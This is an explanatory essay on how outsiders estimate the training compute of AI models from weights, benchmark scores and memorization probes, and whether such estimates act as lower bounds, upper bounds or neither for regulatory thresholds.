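# Whether forensic estimates of AI training compute are lower bounds, upper bounds or neither

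## What is being estimated, and what would make the estimate a bound?

Training compute is the total arithmetic that computers carry out to produce an AI model. Developers know the figure for their own models, at least roughly, but many do not publish it. A forensic estimate is an outsider's attempt to work it out from the finished model alone. The outsider may look at the model's weights, the numbers that make up its file, or at how well the model performs.

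A forensic estimate of training compute can be too low or too high. The developer may have used computation that left no trace in the model, which suggests treating the estimate as a lower bound. Or the developer may have relied on an earlier model and needed far less computation than one would infer from the finished model, in which case the estimate looks more like an upper bound. Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear which computation each side is counting.

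Outsiders want to know a model's training compute mainly because laws use it. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Both rules depend on developers' own reports. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) says that a provider in the EU has two weeks to notify the AI Office after meeting the threshold. The trade publication PPC Land notes that the notification contains the provider's own estimate and its method. Rival states that agreed to cap training could hardly trust reports from each other's laboratories, but an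 estimate that needs only the model would give them a way to check those reports.

### Parameters, tokens and the 6ND rule

Most of the models at issue are large language models, neural networks that read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. A network's parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers that turn the input into a prediction. Training usually starts from random parameters and changes all of them slightly after each batch of text, so that the predictions improve. The unit of account is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or one multiplication. (FLOP per second is something else, the speed of a chip.)

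Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) divides training into two stages. In pre-training, the model learns a simple task, such as next-word prediction, on an enormous body of text. In post-training, the developer tunes it to follow instructions, fit human preferences and improve at skills such as coding. Post-training typically combines supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates worked examples, with reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own attempts and training reinforces the successful ones.

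A short derivation gives the cost of all this. Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of tokens that the model processes in training, with a token counted twice if the model goes over it twice. To process one token, the network multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total. That is two operations per parameter, so the forward pass, which produces the prediction, costs about 2N FLOP per token. The backward pass then works out how each parameter should change. It goes back through the same layers, and where the forward pass did one matrix multiplication it does two: one to find how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and one to carry the error back to the layer before. That costs 4N. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, added the two passes together to get 6N per token, and over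 a whole run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fourteenth of the EU threshold. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists the same figure for this model. The rule can also be checked against Meta's own figure for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as Meta reports. That is above the EU threshold and below California's.

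The rule leaves out some work, chiefly the cost of comparing each token with the others in its context, which grows as the context gets longer. This omission makes little difference for ordinary pre-training. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted every operation for six models of between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals were between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. An examiner who knows N and D can therefore estimate the pre-training compute of a standard model to within about ten percent. Anyone who holds the weights can count N, but the file does not record D.

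A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so N in the rule has to mean the active parameters. Trinity Large, another model in the *ÜberWeb* list, has 400 billion parameters in total and 13 billion active ones. For 17 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count would give 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about thirty times too high and would wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

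The other complication is reinforcement learning, which takes more compute per token because the model first has to generate the text it trains on. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) puts this at 8N per generated token, 2N for generating it and 6N for training on it. According to the research group Epoch AI, most language models used about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training until around September 2024, when developers of "reasoning models" found ways to scale up post-training. How far the balance could shift is still unclear, but *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives one indication from small models trained to play chess. For a model of 20 million parameters, the share of compute best spent on reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. Applying 6ND only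 to the pre-training tokens of a recent model may therefore leave out a sizeable part of the run's compute.

### Scaling laws and the reference recipe

An examiner who does not know D can instead estimate compute from a scaling law, an empirical regularity that connects a model's size, data and compute to its loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text (lower is better). Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell along smooth power laws. Their exponent for compute was about 0.05, which means that ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%. Developers use such a curve to predict how well a model will perform with a given amount of compute. A forensic examiner uses it in reverse, to infer the compute from the model's performance. Because the curve is so flat, an error of 1% in the loss becomes an error of roughly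 20% in the compute.

The curve also assumes that the developer spent the compute well. For a fixed budget C, a larger model leaves fewer tokens to train it on. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models to find the best compromise, and one of their methods was to fit the loss with a formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for having too little data. For a fixed product ND, the loss is lowest when a small shift from parameters to data would raise the second term by as much as it lowers the third. If the two exponents are equal, this happens at a constant ratio of tokens to parameters, D/N = (B/A)^(1/α). Training at this ratio is compute-optimal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*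 (2025) derives the ratio and notes that the usual figure of 20 tokens per parameter corresponds to α of about 0.35 and B about 2.85 times A. Hoffmann and colleagues project that compute-optimal training of a model with 10 billion parameters takes 205 billion tokens and 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" compared two models with the same compute budget. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every evaluation, including MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, where it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. An examiner who estimated Gopher's compute from its performance, assuming its parameters and training tokens were well balanced, would therefore have put the compute too low.

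Developers also sometimes deliberately train a small model far past the compute-optimal point, a practice called overtraining, because small models take less compute to run. Meta (2024) put the compute-optimal amount of training data for an 8-billion-parameter model at about 200 billion tokens, but trained Llama 3 8B on up to 15 trillion because the model kept improving. Meta also said that a larger model could have matched the 8B model's performance with less training compute.

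Any estimate of compute from performance assumes a reference recipe, meaning a particular training method, data quality, and split of the compute budget between model size and amount of data. The estimate will be too low if the developer's real recipe was worse than the reference, and too high if it was better.

### Final-run, lineage and development compute

So far "the compute" has meant the amount used in one training run. People who argue about estimates often mean something larger, and the difference can determine who is right. The following invented example shows how.

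Suppose a company wants a small, capable model. It first trains a large model and uses it to generate training text. These two steps take 14 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It then trains a small model on that text, starting from random weights, which takes 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Before releasing the small model, it also uses 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on trial runs and a failed version of that model.

| Quantity | What it counts | In the example |
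|---|---|---|
| Final-run compute | The training run that directly produced the finished weights | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| Lineage compute | The final run, plus the compute behind every earlier model whose weights or outputs fed into it | 15 × 10²⁴ |
| Development compute | The lineage, plus failed runs, experiments and discarded branches | 21 × 10²⁴ |

Suppose an examiner tests the released model, compares it with ordinary models of similar ability and arrives at an estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is four times the final-run compute and about a quarter of the lineage compute. The examiner has made no measurement error, but the figure is an overestimate for the final run and an underestimate for the lineage. The European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP falls between the final-run and lineage totals.

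Meta, for example, used its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to improve the smaller ones during post-training, so the lineage compute of the final 8-billion-parameter model includes at least part of a far larger run. For development compute, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs made up between 9.6% and 22.6% of research compute spending at three companies. These figures measure spending across all of a company's models. Final runs may well account for a higher share of operations, because experiments tend to use their chips less efficiently.

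Published totals mix these quantities, often with little comment. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, includes the pre-trained base model in a model's training compute, which is a step towards counting lineage. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) covers small models that learn partly from a larger teacher. Its formula includes the operations the teacher performs while scoring the student's training text, but not those used to train the teacher. This is sensible for a paper comparing ways to train a student, but the total falls well short of all the compute that contributed to the student's abilities.

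Development compute is always at least as large as lineage compute, which is always at least as large as final-run compute. A lower bound on final-run compute is therefore a lower bound on all three, and an upper bound on development compute is an upper bound on all three. The reverse inferences don't hold. For example, even if a model's lineage used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, its own training run may have been small.

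### What counts as a bound

The true compute cannot fall below a lower bound or exceed an upper bound. A point estimate is a best guess, normally given with an error range. Epoch AI, for instance, labels its estimates "confident", "likely" or "speculative", meaning that the 90% confidence interval extends by a factor of 3, 10 or 31 respectively in either direction. The interval for a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ would run from about 1.3 × 10²³, far below the European threshold, to 1.2 × 10²⁶, above the Californian one.

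The bottom of such a range is a lower bound only in a statistical sense. If a 90% interval misses equally often on each side, the truth falls below its lower end 5% of the time, so the bound holds in 95% of cases. A logical bound, by contrast, can fail only if one of its premises is false or something physically impossible happened. An example in Epoch AI's guide includes both an estimate and a logical upper bound. OpenAI trained its image model iGPT-L for about 2,500 days of chip time on a chip whose peak speed is 125 trillion operations per second. Multiplying these gives 2.7 × 10²² FLOP, which is the most the run can have used if both figures are right. Epoch AI estimates 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP by assuming that the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed, which could be too high or too low.

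The 95% in a statistical bound also has to refer to a particular population of models. An examiner calibrates a method on models whose compute is public, and the error rate describes models like those. A developer who has something to hide, or who has found a much better method, is not a random draw from that group. For the invented company above, even if the examiner could claim an error of only a factor of 3, the range would start at 1.3 × 10²⁴, which is above the 1 × 10²⁴ that the final run took. The 5% allows for one such miss. But if every developer starts to train small models on the output of large ones, such misses will no longer be rare and the 95% figure will be wrong.

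Bounds also differ in what they assume. An unconditional bound holds whatever the developer did, and it is hard to derive a useful one from the finished model alone. If someone copies the weights of a large existing model and trains them for a few more minutes, the new model is as capable as the old one, but its final run used very little compute. High capability therefore does not imply high final-run compute. The model does not establish a ceiling either, because a developer can always run more computation and discard the result. The iGPT-L ceiling came from facts about chips and time, which a forensic examiner does not have.

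A conditional lower bound is a claim that the compute was at least a given amount if certain assumptions hold, for example that the developer's method was no more efficient than the reference recipe and that no earlier model contributed. Such a bound is useful only if someone can check the assumptions. A bound can be both conditional and statistical, and in practice most forensic bounds would be both.

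### The argument from waste and the argument from a strong teacher

In its simple form, the argument from waste is that reaching a given level of performance takes some minimum amount of compute. A developer can use more than that, through poor data, a badly chosen model size, overtraining or failed runs, but cannot use less. So if the examiner works out the minimum, the estimate is a lower bound on the compute actually used.

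The opposing argument is based on distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger teacher. Those outputs are better training material than ordinary text, so the student reaches a level of performance that would have taken much more compute to reach without the teacher. An examiner who infers compute from the student's performance, assuming it learned without help, therefore overestimates the compute used to train it.

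The argument from waste is valid for the true minimum, the least compute with which any method could produce the model, but nobody knows that number. An examiner has only the minimum for the reference recipe. Kaplan and colleagues used the symbol C_min for an estimate of the least compute needed to reach a given loss, which they based on one family of networks trained on one collection of web text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues compared the model sizes recommended by those scaling laws with the sizes recommended by their own. At 10²¹ FLOP, the earlier laws recommended about 4.7 billion parameters and the new ones about 2.9 billion. They trained a model close to each size with the same compute, and the smaller one did better. The earlier estimate was therefore not the true minimum, partly because of the schedule on which the learning rate declined in the earlier experiments.

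The true compute and the reference figure are both at least as large as the real minimum, but that does not determine which of the two is larger. To conclude that the true compute is at least the reference figure, we have to assume that this developer's recipe was no better than the reference, which cannot be inferred from the model's performance.

The argument from a strong teacher is well founded for final-run compute but much weaker for lineage compute, which includes the teacher's own training. If the teacher was more capable than the student and was itself trained from scratch with something like the reference recipe, its training probably used more compute than the examiner's estimate for the student. The estimate would then be below the lineage compute, as in the invented example. Counting the teacher's training is of little help to someone who wants to know whether a particular company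 has the hardware for a large run, since the teacher may be another company's model.

Failed runs, which people often cite as waste, count only toward development compute. They can make that total many times larger without changing final-run compute. Someone who defends the lower bound by pointing to failed runs and a critic who points to distillation may both be right about the same model, because they mean different quantities. Overtraining is waste within the final run, so it affects the quantity the critic means. If a small model was both distilled and overtrained, distillation pulls its final-run compute below the estimate and overtraining pushes it above, and the net result depends on which effect is larger.

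Better methods are harder to account for by careful counting than a teacher model is. The teacher's compute is included if the count covers the model's whole lineage rather than only the final training run. But if a developer has found a way to get the same performance from half the operations, the saving can apply to the final run, the teacher and the experiments alike, and no broader count will include operations that were never performed.

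## How is compute estimated from a finished model, and how accurate are the results?

A model's file stores its parameters in arrays, whose sizes add up to the parameter count. If the developer has published only the design, an examiner can calculate the count from that. Epoch AI does this layer by layer for the original Transformer, the translation model from which today's language models descend, and arrives at 210 million parameters, close to the 213 million its developers reported. About 62 million of these are in tables that turn words into lists of numbers. The network looks up entries in these tables instead of multiplying by them, so they add almost no training compute. In today's large models, the tables are a small share of the total. For a mixture-of-experts model, the examiner can calculate the active parameters using the configuration file that comes with the weights, which also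 lists how many experts process each token.

The number of training tokens cannot be worked out from a model's size, because training changes the same parameters over and over. Llama 3 8B would take up as much disk space after one trillion tokens as after fifteen trillion. An examiner who assumes the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gets 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP for that model, roughly one ninetieth of the compute that Meta used.

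The amount of training text a model retains might indicate how many tokens it was trained on. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the most a network can store by training small GPT-style networks on random strings of tokens. Such strings contain no patterns to learn, so a network can predict them better than chance only if it has stored them. They enlarged the dataset until the amount stored stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits.

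At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 3.6 gigabytes, while Morris and colleagues put 15 trillion tokens of training text at around 7 terabytes. The memory could be full after about one two-thousandth of the training, and from then on the amount stored can't be used to estimate how long training continued. The figure is extrapolated, since the networks in their capacity table had at most 7 million parameters and this model is a thousand times larger, but the gap between the model's capacity and the size of the training text is wide enough that this hardly matters.

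An examiner who has the weights can estimate D more directly by measuring the model's loss on ordinary text, putting that loss and N into the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, and solving for D. For a well-trained model, this estimate is sensitive to small errors in the loss because the term containing D is small. With the constants they fitted, a model with the size and training data of Llama 3 8B should have a loss of about 1.95, of which only 0.08 comes from having limited data. A 1% error in the loss is nearly a quarter of that term and changes the inferred number of tokens by a factor of more than two. The constants are also specific to one collection of text and one tokenizer, and post-training shifts the loss too.

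Researchers have also tried to judge how well a network is trained from the values of its weights, not just their number. Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, released 120,000 small image classifiers and predicted each one's accuracy from simple statistics of its weights. The predictions explained more than 98% of the variation in accuracy (R² above 0.98). In the same year, Martin, Peng and Mahoney examined hundreds of published networks in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks without access to training or testing data*. They found that the distribution of eigenvalues in the weight matrices helps to separate well-trained networks from poorly trained ones.

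Both results are about how good a network is, so they leave an examiner with the same problem as measuring quality directly. A predictor of training tokens would need a large collection of big models that differ in how long they trained. Few such language models are available. The two calibration sets described later in this section, for example, contain 93 and 19 models.

### Reading compute off benchmark scores

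In practice, then, the usual evidence is behaviour, which also works for models that users can reach only through an API, the interface that takes in text and returns the model's answer. Epoch AI prefers to count operations or to work from hardware records. When it lacks the details for either, it uses benchmark scores, roughly as follows:

1. Collect scores on many benchmarks for models with known training compute, such as Llama 3, Mistral Large and Nemotron 4.
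2. For each benchmark, fit a curve of score against compute. Epoch AI uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts flat, climbs, and flattens again near the top.
3. Take the score of a model with unknown compute, find the point on the curve with that score, and read off the compute.
4. Cross-validate, which here means leaving out some of the scores and checking that the estimates remain reasonable.

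An invented benchmark shows how the third step behaves. Let C be training compute, and suppose the fitted curve is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5 × (log₁₀C − 24.5)))

The midpoint, where models score 50%, is at 10^24.5 or about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the slope is 1.5 for each factor of ten in compute. Turning the formula round gives

log₁₀C = 24.5 + ln(score / (1 − score)) / 1.5

For a score of 75%, the fraction inside the logarithm is 3, its logarithm is 1.10, and dividing by 1.5 gives 0.73. The estimate is 10^25.23, or 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Raising the score from 95% to 97% more than doubles the estimate, from 2.9 × 10²⁶ to 6.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while going from 50% to 52% adds only 13%. Near the ceiling, a handful of badly worded questions can change the score more than a large difference in compute would, so an examiner has to keep finding harder benchmarks as models improve.

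Using many benchmarks reduces this sort of noise but does much less to correct for differences between developers. Suppose one company has better training data than was used for the reference models, and its model scores 85% where a typical model with the same compute would score 75%. The curve then gives 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 1.7 × 10²⁵. If the better data helps on every benchmark, every curve overstates the compute, and so does the average. Cross-validation will not reveal this bias, because the remaining scores have the same bias as those left out.

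Epoch AI's remedy is to restrict the fit to models of similar efficiency. For its figures on leading 2024 models, it used only reference models about as efficient as the Llama 3 family or more efficient. That choice sets the reference recipe. If the group had been older models that needed three times the compute for the same scores, the estimates would have been three times higher. The examiner therefore has to judge how efficient the unknown model is before estimating its compute.

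Epoch AI combines the benchmark result with what it knows about a developer's computing resources, so a published figure may not rest purely on forensic evidence from the model. It also warns against using these estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, because the estimates are already based on that relationship.

Epoch AI's confidence labels, with error factors of 3, 10 and 31, cover every kind of record in its database. Each label describes the least certain of three entries: compute, parameters and dataset size. A figure calculated from a known number of chips and days still falls within the factor of 3, even if how busy the chips were is a guess. The figure for GPT-4 has a factor of 31 because it relies on second-hand reports about hardware and training time. The labels are based on judgments of how uncertain each input is, so they don't measure the error rate of the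 benchmark method.

The invented model's estimate is 1.7 × 10²⁵, so even an error of a factor of 3 could put its true compute below the European threshold of 10²⁵. If the error could be a factor of 31, an estimate would have to exceed 3.1 × 10²⁶ for the whole range to be above the threshold, which on the invented curve requires a score above 95%.

### Inferring size from what a model remembers

Two studies from 2026 tried to estimate only the number of parameters in a model whose weights are secret. Outsiders had mostly guessed this number from an API's price and speed, which also depend on the provider's chips and profit margin. Both studies instead rely on the idea that a model has to store what it memorises in its parameters.

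*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from its answers to 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The easiest tier asks for the capital of Norway, among other facts, and the hardest includes the body of water into which the Bolshaya Khopa, a river in northern Russia, flows. Factual recall is meant to be a better gauge of size than reasoning because a model cannot work out a founding year it has never seen, as it can the answer to a mathematics problem. Li's comparison with ordinary benchmarks supports this. Across 30 open models, size explained 90% of the variation in scores on the factual questions, but only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Part of the reason for the difference is that newer models reason better than older ones of the same size.

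The storage limit alone gives a guaranteed minimum size that is far too low to be useful for a frontier model. Li estimates that the year an institution was founded carries about 9 bits of information. Answering all 1,400 questions would then take about 12,600 bits, which a network of 3,500 parameters could hold at 3.6 bits per parameter. The questions are therefore useful only as a sample for inferring how much else the model knows, and that inference depends on calibration with other models.

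To calibrate the method, Li fitted a straight line relating the share of correct answers to the logarithm of the parameter count for 93 open-weight models. The share rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. To test the line, Li left out one model at a time, refitted it and predicted the missing model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48. The prediction was within a factor of 2 for 72% of the models and within a factor of 3 for 86%. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of about 3.2 in either direction.

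Some individual errors are much larger. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, was estimated at 1.5 trillion, and Hermes 4, with 405 billion, at 58 billion. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion, was estimated at 2.2 trillion when it could reason before answering and at 181 billion when it could not, although the weights were the same. Li's calibration set excludes models that refuse to an extreme degree or that post-training had damaged, so the error figures describe reasonably well-behaved models, and an examiner does not know whether an unfamiliar model is one.

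Refusals are the main reason that Li treats the estimates for some models as lower bounds. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 72.6% of the questions correctly, while the later Claude Sonnet 4 answered 51.1% correctly and refused 85% of the questions in the fifth tier. On Li's line, that difference in accuracy corresponds to a factor of about 22 in model size. If Sonnet 4 could have answered the questions it refused, its estimate is far too low. Refusals can only lower an estimate, but other factors can raise one. The estimate for DeepSeek V4 Flash is five times too high, perhaps because its training data was unusually rich in facts, so it is not a lower bound.

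The estimates for the largest closed models attracted attention but proved unreliable. The first version of the paper estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. In *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the code and found two faults. About 9% of the questions, mostly hard ones, were ambiguous or had wrong answers. The code also raised any negative tier score to zero, although the original paper said that a confident wrong answer would cost a point. This floor helped small models most, since they guess more, so scores rose less with model size. With the floor, a score ten percentage points higher implied a model about five times larger, compared with a little over twice as large without it.

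Correcting both faults lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC offer this figure as evidence that the estimates depend heavily on choices of method, not as the right answer. Li replied with estimates for GPT-5.5 from various combinations of scoring rule and calibration set, which ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, and conceded that the method currently "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers, removes faulty questions and reports ranges.

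A better statistical fit would probably not settle the matter. Li originally chose the scoring rule that best fit the open models, but rules that fit them about equally well give widely different estimates for GPT-5.5. Very few open models have more than a trillion parameters, so estimates for the largest closed models rely on extrapolating the fitted line, and small changes in its slope greatly affect those estimates.

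*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) measures verbatim recall instead. It uses 37 famous texts that almost any large training set will contain, among them *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the United States Constitution. A model receives a fragment of 4 to 24 tokens and has to supply the next word. Nikolić samples 100 places in each text at each of six fragment lengths and tries five wordings of the request, counting the model as correct if any of them succeeds. Four obscure recent texts provide a baseline for ordinary guessing. Each model ends up with a profile of 444 accuracy figures.

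Nikolić derives a lower bound on a model's size from the profiles in two ways. The first reduces each profile to a single number that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then fits a curve from that number to size. Nikolić calibrated the curve on 19 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. When each was left out in turn, all 19 predictions fell within a factor of two of the true size, so Nikolić uses half the predicted size as the bound. The second method compares the unknown model with each of the 19. If the unknown model predicts the famous texts significantly better than a reference model does, Nikolić infers that it is at least as large. The final bound is the higher of the two results.

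The method assumes that models have had about the same exposure to the texts. In support, Nikolić shows that the 37 texts rank similarly from easy to hard across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. This is some evidence for the assumption, but the rankings would also be similar if some texts were more predictable than others.

The real test was on 16 open mixture-of-experts models that were not part of the calibration. By Nikolić's count, all 16 lower bounds were valid, ranging from 11% to 86% of the model's true size. The loosest was for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has 1 trillion parameters and was given a bound of 111 billion.

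The tightest of the 16 bounds appears to be wrong. Nikolić lists Microsoft's WizardLM-2 8x22B at 176 billion parameters, the product of the two numbers in its name, and derives a bound of 151 billion. But Microsoft built that model on Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, whose experts share some layers, and Li lists Mixtral at 141 billion, which would make the bound too high. Fifteen out of 16 is still a good result for a method that uses only text. But even if all 16 bounds had held, the method's failure rate could still be as high as 17% at the usual 95% confidence level.

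The bound is also likely to fail occasionally. When Nikolić ran the contest between dense models of known size, about 9% of the verdicts that one model was larger were wrong. An unknown model is compared with 19 references, and the largest one it beats is kept, so such an error has several chances to raise the bound. The factor of two makes the bound conservative, but this selection makes it less so.

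### Twelve billion parameters or 137 billion?

Nikolić notes a large disagreement with Li over the size of "GPT Mini", one of OpenAI's small models. Nikolić's lower bound is 12 billion parameters, while Li's figure is supposedly 137 billion.

The two figures seem to belong to different models. Nikolić's conservative bound of 12 billion applies to GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. The 137 billion matches the bottom of the 90% interval for GPT-5 mini in the first version of Li's paper, which gave a central estimate of 410 billion.

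The gap is wider when the two studies' central estimates are compared. GPT-5.4 mini answered 64.4% of Li's revised questions correctly, which corresponds to about 340 billion parameters on the calibration line. GPT-4.1 mini answered 67.1% correctly, which corresponds to about 500 billion. Nikolić's central estimate for both models is 21 billion, which he deliberately lowers to 12 billion to allow for error, a change of less than a factor of two. Li's central estimates are 16 and 24 times Nikolić's, far outside the error margins that either study found among open models.

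Some of this may come from how the models are built. Nikolić calibrated on dense models, and the central estimate was below the total parameter count for most of the mixture-of-experts models, by a factor of five in the worst case. If OpenAI's small models are mixtures of experts, that could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

The two methods sometimes roughly agree. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Nikolić's central estimate is 563 billion parameters and Li's line gives about 760 billion. But for OpenAI's larger GPT-4.1, the figures are 122 billion and roughly 2.2 trillion. This gap seems to come at least partly from something specific to OpenAI's models. Post-training may have made them worse at continuing famous texts word for word without reducing their knowledge of facts, which would make Nikolić's estimates too low. Or OpenAI's training data may be unusually rich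 in obscure facts, which would make Li's too high. Without the models' true sizes, neither study can show which explanation is right.

Whichever is right, a lower bound of 12 billion is consistent with a true size of 340 billion, though at 3.5% of that size it would be nearly useless. A point estimate of 21 billion would be wrong if the true size were 340 billion. Nikolić overlooks this distinction at one point, taking the identical lower bounds for the 4.1 and 5.4 generations as a sign that OpenAI kept to "a strict parameter ceiling". Two models with the same lower bound can differ in size by any amount, so the bounds cannot show that there was a ceiling.

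### From size to compute

An examiner who has a correct lower bound on a model's size, N, also needs a lower bound on the number of training tokens, D, to get a lower bound on compute from C ≈ 6ND.

The N in that formula is the number of active parameters, but recall measures something closer to the total. Li found that among mixture-of-experts models, the total explained 67% of the variation in factual knowledge and the active count only 41%, as expected if facts are spread over all the experts. Four models that appear in both studies and have both counts in their names show how this affects a bound. All figures are in billions of parameters.

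| Model | Total | Active | Li's estimate | Nikolić's central estimate | Nikolić's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 | 17 | 356 | 156 | 111 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 | 10 | 216 | 64 | 35 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 80 | 3 | 106 | 51 | 35 |
| ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B | 300 | 47 | 73 | 89 | 44 |

All four of Nikolić's bounds are valid for the total parameter count. Three of them are far above the active parameter count, and the bound for Qwen3-Next is nearly twelve times as high. Li's estimate for Qwen3.5-397B is within about 10% of the true total but 21 times the active count. Measuring total size more accurately would not fix this, because even the exact total would overstate the compute used per token just as much.

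The examiner also lacks D, the number of training tokens. Training a network with 405 billion parameters, all of them active, on only 100 billion tokens uses 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of what Llama 3 8B took, though the network is fifty times larger. A model with so little training would presumably remember less, so recall must depend on training as well as size. The same questions could perhaps be calibrated against compute, but Li and Nikolić both calibrate only against parameters.

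Estimating D from an assumed ratio of tokens to parameters makes the uncertainty worse. If D is a fixed multiple of N, compute grows with the square of N, so any error factor in size is squared too. Li's interval of a factor of 3.2 either way for size becomes a factor of about 10 either way for compute, even if every parameter is active and the assumed ratio is right. The ratio can also be wrong by a factor of more than 90, as it is for Llama 3 8B.

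Even when N and D are both known, the company that released a model may not have done most of the training. The two largest models in Nikolić's calibration set are Hermes 3 and Hermes 4, from Nous Research. Each has 405 billion parameters, and a size test that reported this would be correct. But Nous Research started from the weights of Meta's largest Llama model, which Meta had used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and trained them further with a small fraction of that compute. The lineage compute of the Hermes models is therefore above the European threshold, while their final-run compute is far below it. The parameter count is the same whether a company trained the weights from scratch or downloaded them, though Li's test based on shared wrong answers may point to a common ancestor.

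## How much compute can a finished model hide?

A forensic estimate is too low when the developer ran operations that did little to improve the finished model, or when the model scores below its ability in the examiner's tests. Only some of those operations were part of the final training run.

| Why the estimate is too low | Adds to final-run compute? | Adds to development compute? |
|---|---|---|
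| Overtraining | Yes | Yes |
| Poor settings or poor data in the final run | Yes | Yes |
| Steps lost in a crash and repeated | Yes | Yes |
| Training that later training overwrites | Yes | Yes |
| Experiments, failed runs and discarded branches | No | Yes |
| A model that scores below its ability | No | No |

### Poor settings, poor data and lost work

The learning rate sets how much each batch of text changes the parameters, and developers usually lower it gradually over the run. Hoffmann and colleagues tried schedules for lowering it that were up to five times longer than the run, and found that the model was clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25% longer. A developer who plans a long run and stops early therefore gets a weaker model for the same compute, and an examiner who estimates compute from performance will underestimate it.

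Repeated data has a similar effect. Under the 6ND rule, a token counts in full each time the model trains on it, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, points out that repeated tokens are less useful than fresh ones. They may still help the model to memorise rare facts. Training for ten passes over a small collection of text takes as much compute as one pass over a collection ten times larger, and usually teaches the model less.

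Crashes add a smaller amount. If a run saves a copy of the model every 1,000 steps, a crash wipes out 500 steps on average, which the developer has to repeat. Twenty crashes in a run of 100,000 steps would add 10% to the final-run compute. Idle time during repairs adds no operations.

Later training can also undo earlier training, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, so the examiner sees only the abilities that survived. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters on conversation data and tested them on six tasks unrelated to following instructions. All four lost some of their general ability, and they lost more at higher learning rates, even when they had learned the conversation data equally well.

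For these reasons, a larger training run does not always produce a better model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which is older and generally weaker. Ranking the two models by performance would therefore put their training compute in the wrong order.

### Experiments and abandoned runs

The best evidence on compute outside final runs is financial. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Press reports gave $3 billion for training, plus $1 billion as one year's share of research compute costs spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took that to mean two years, so it counted research compute as $2 billion.

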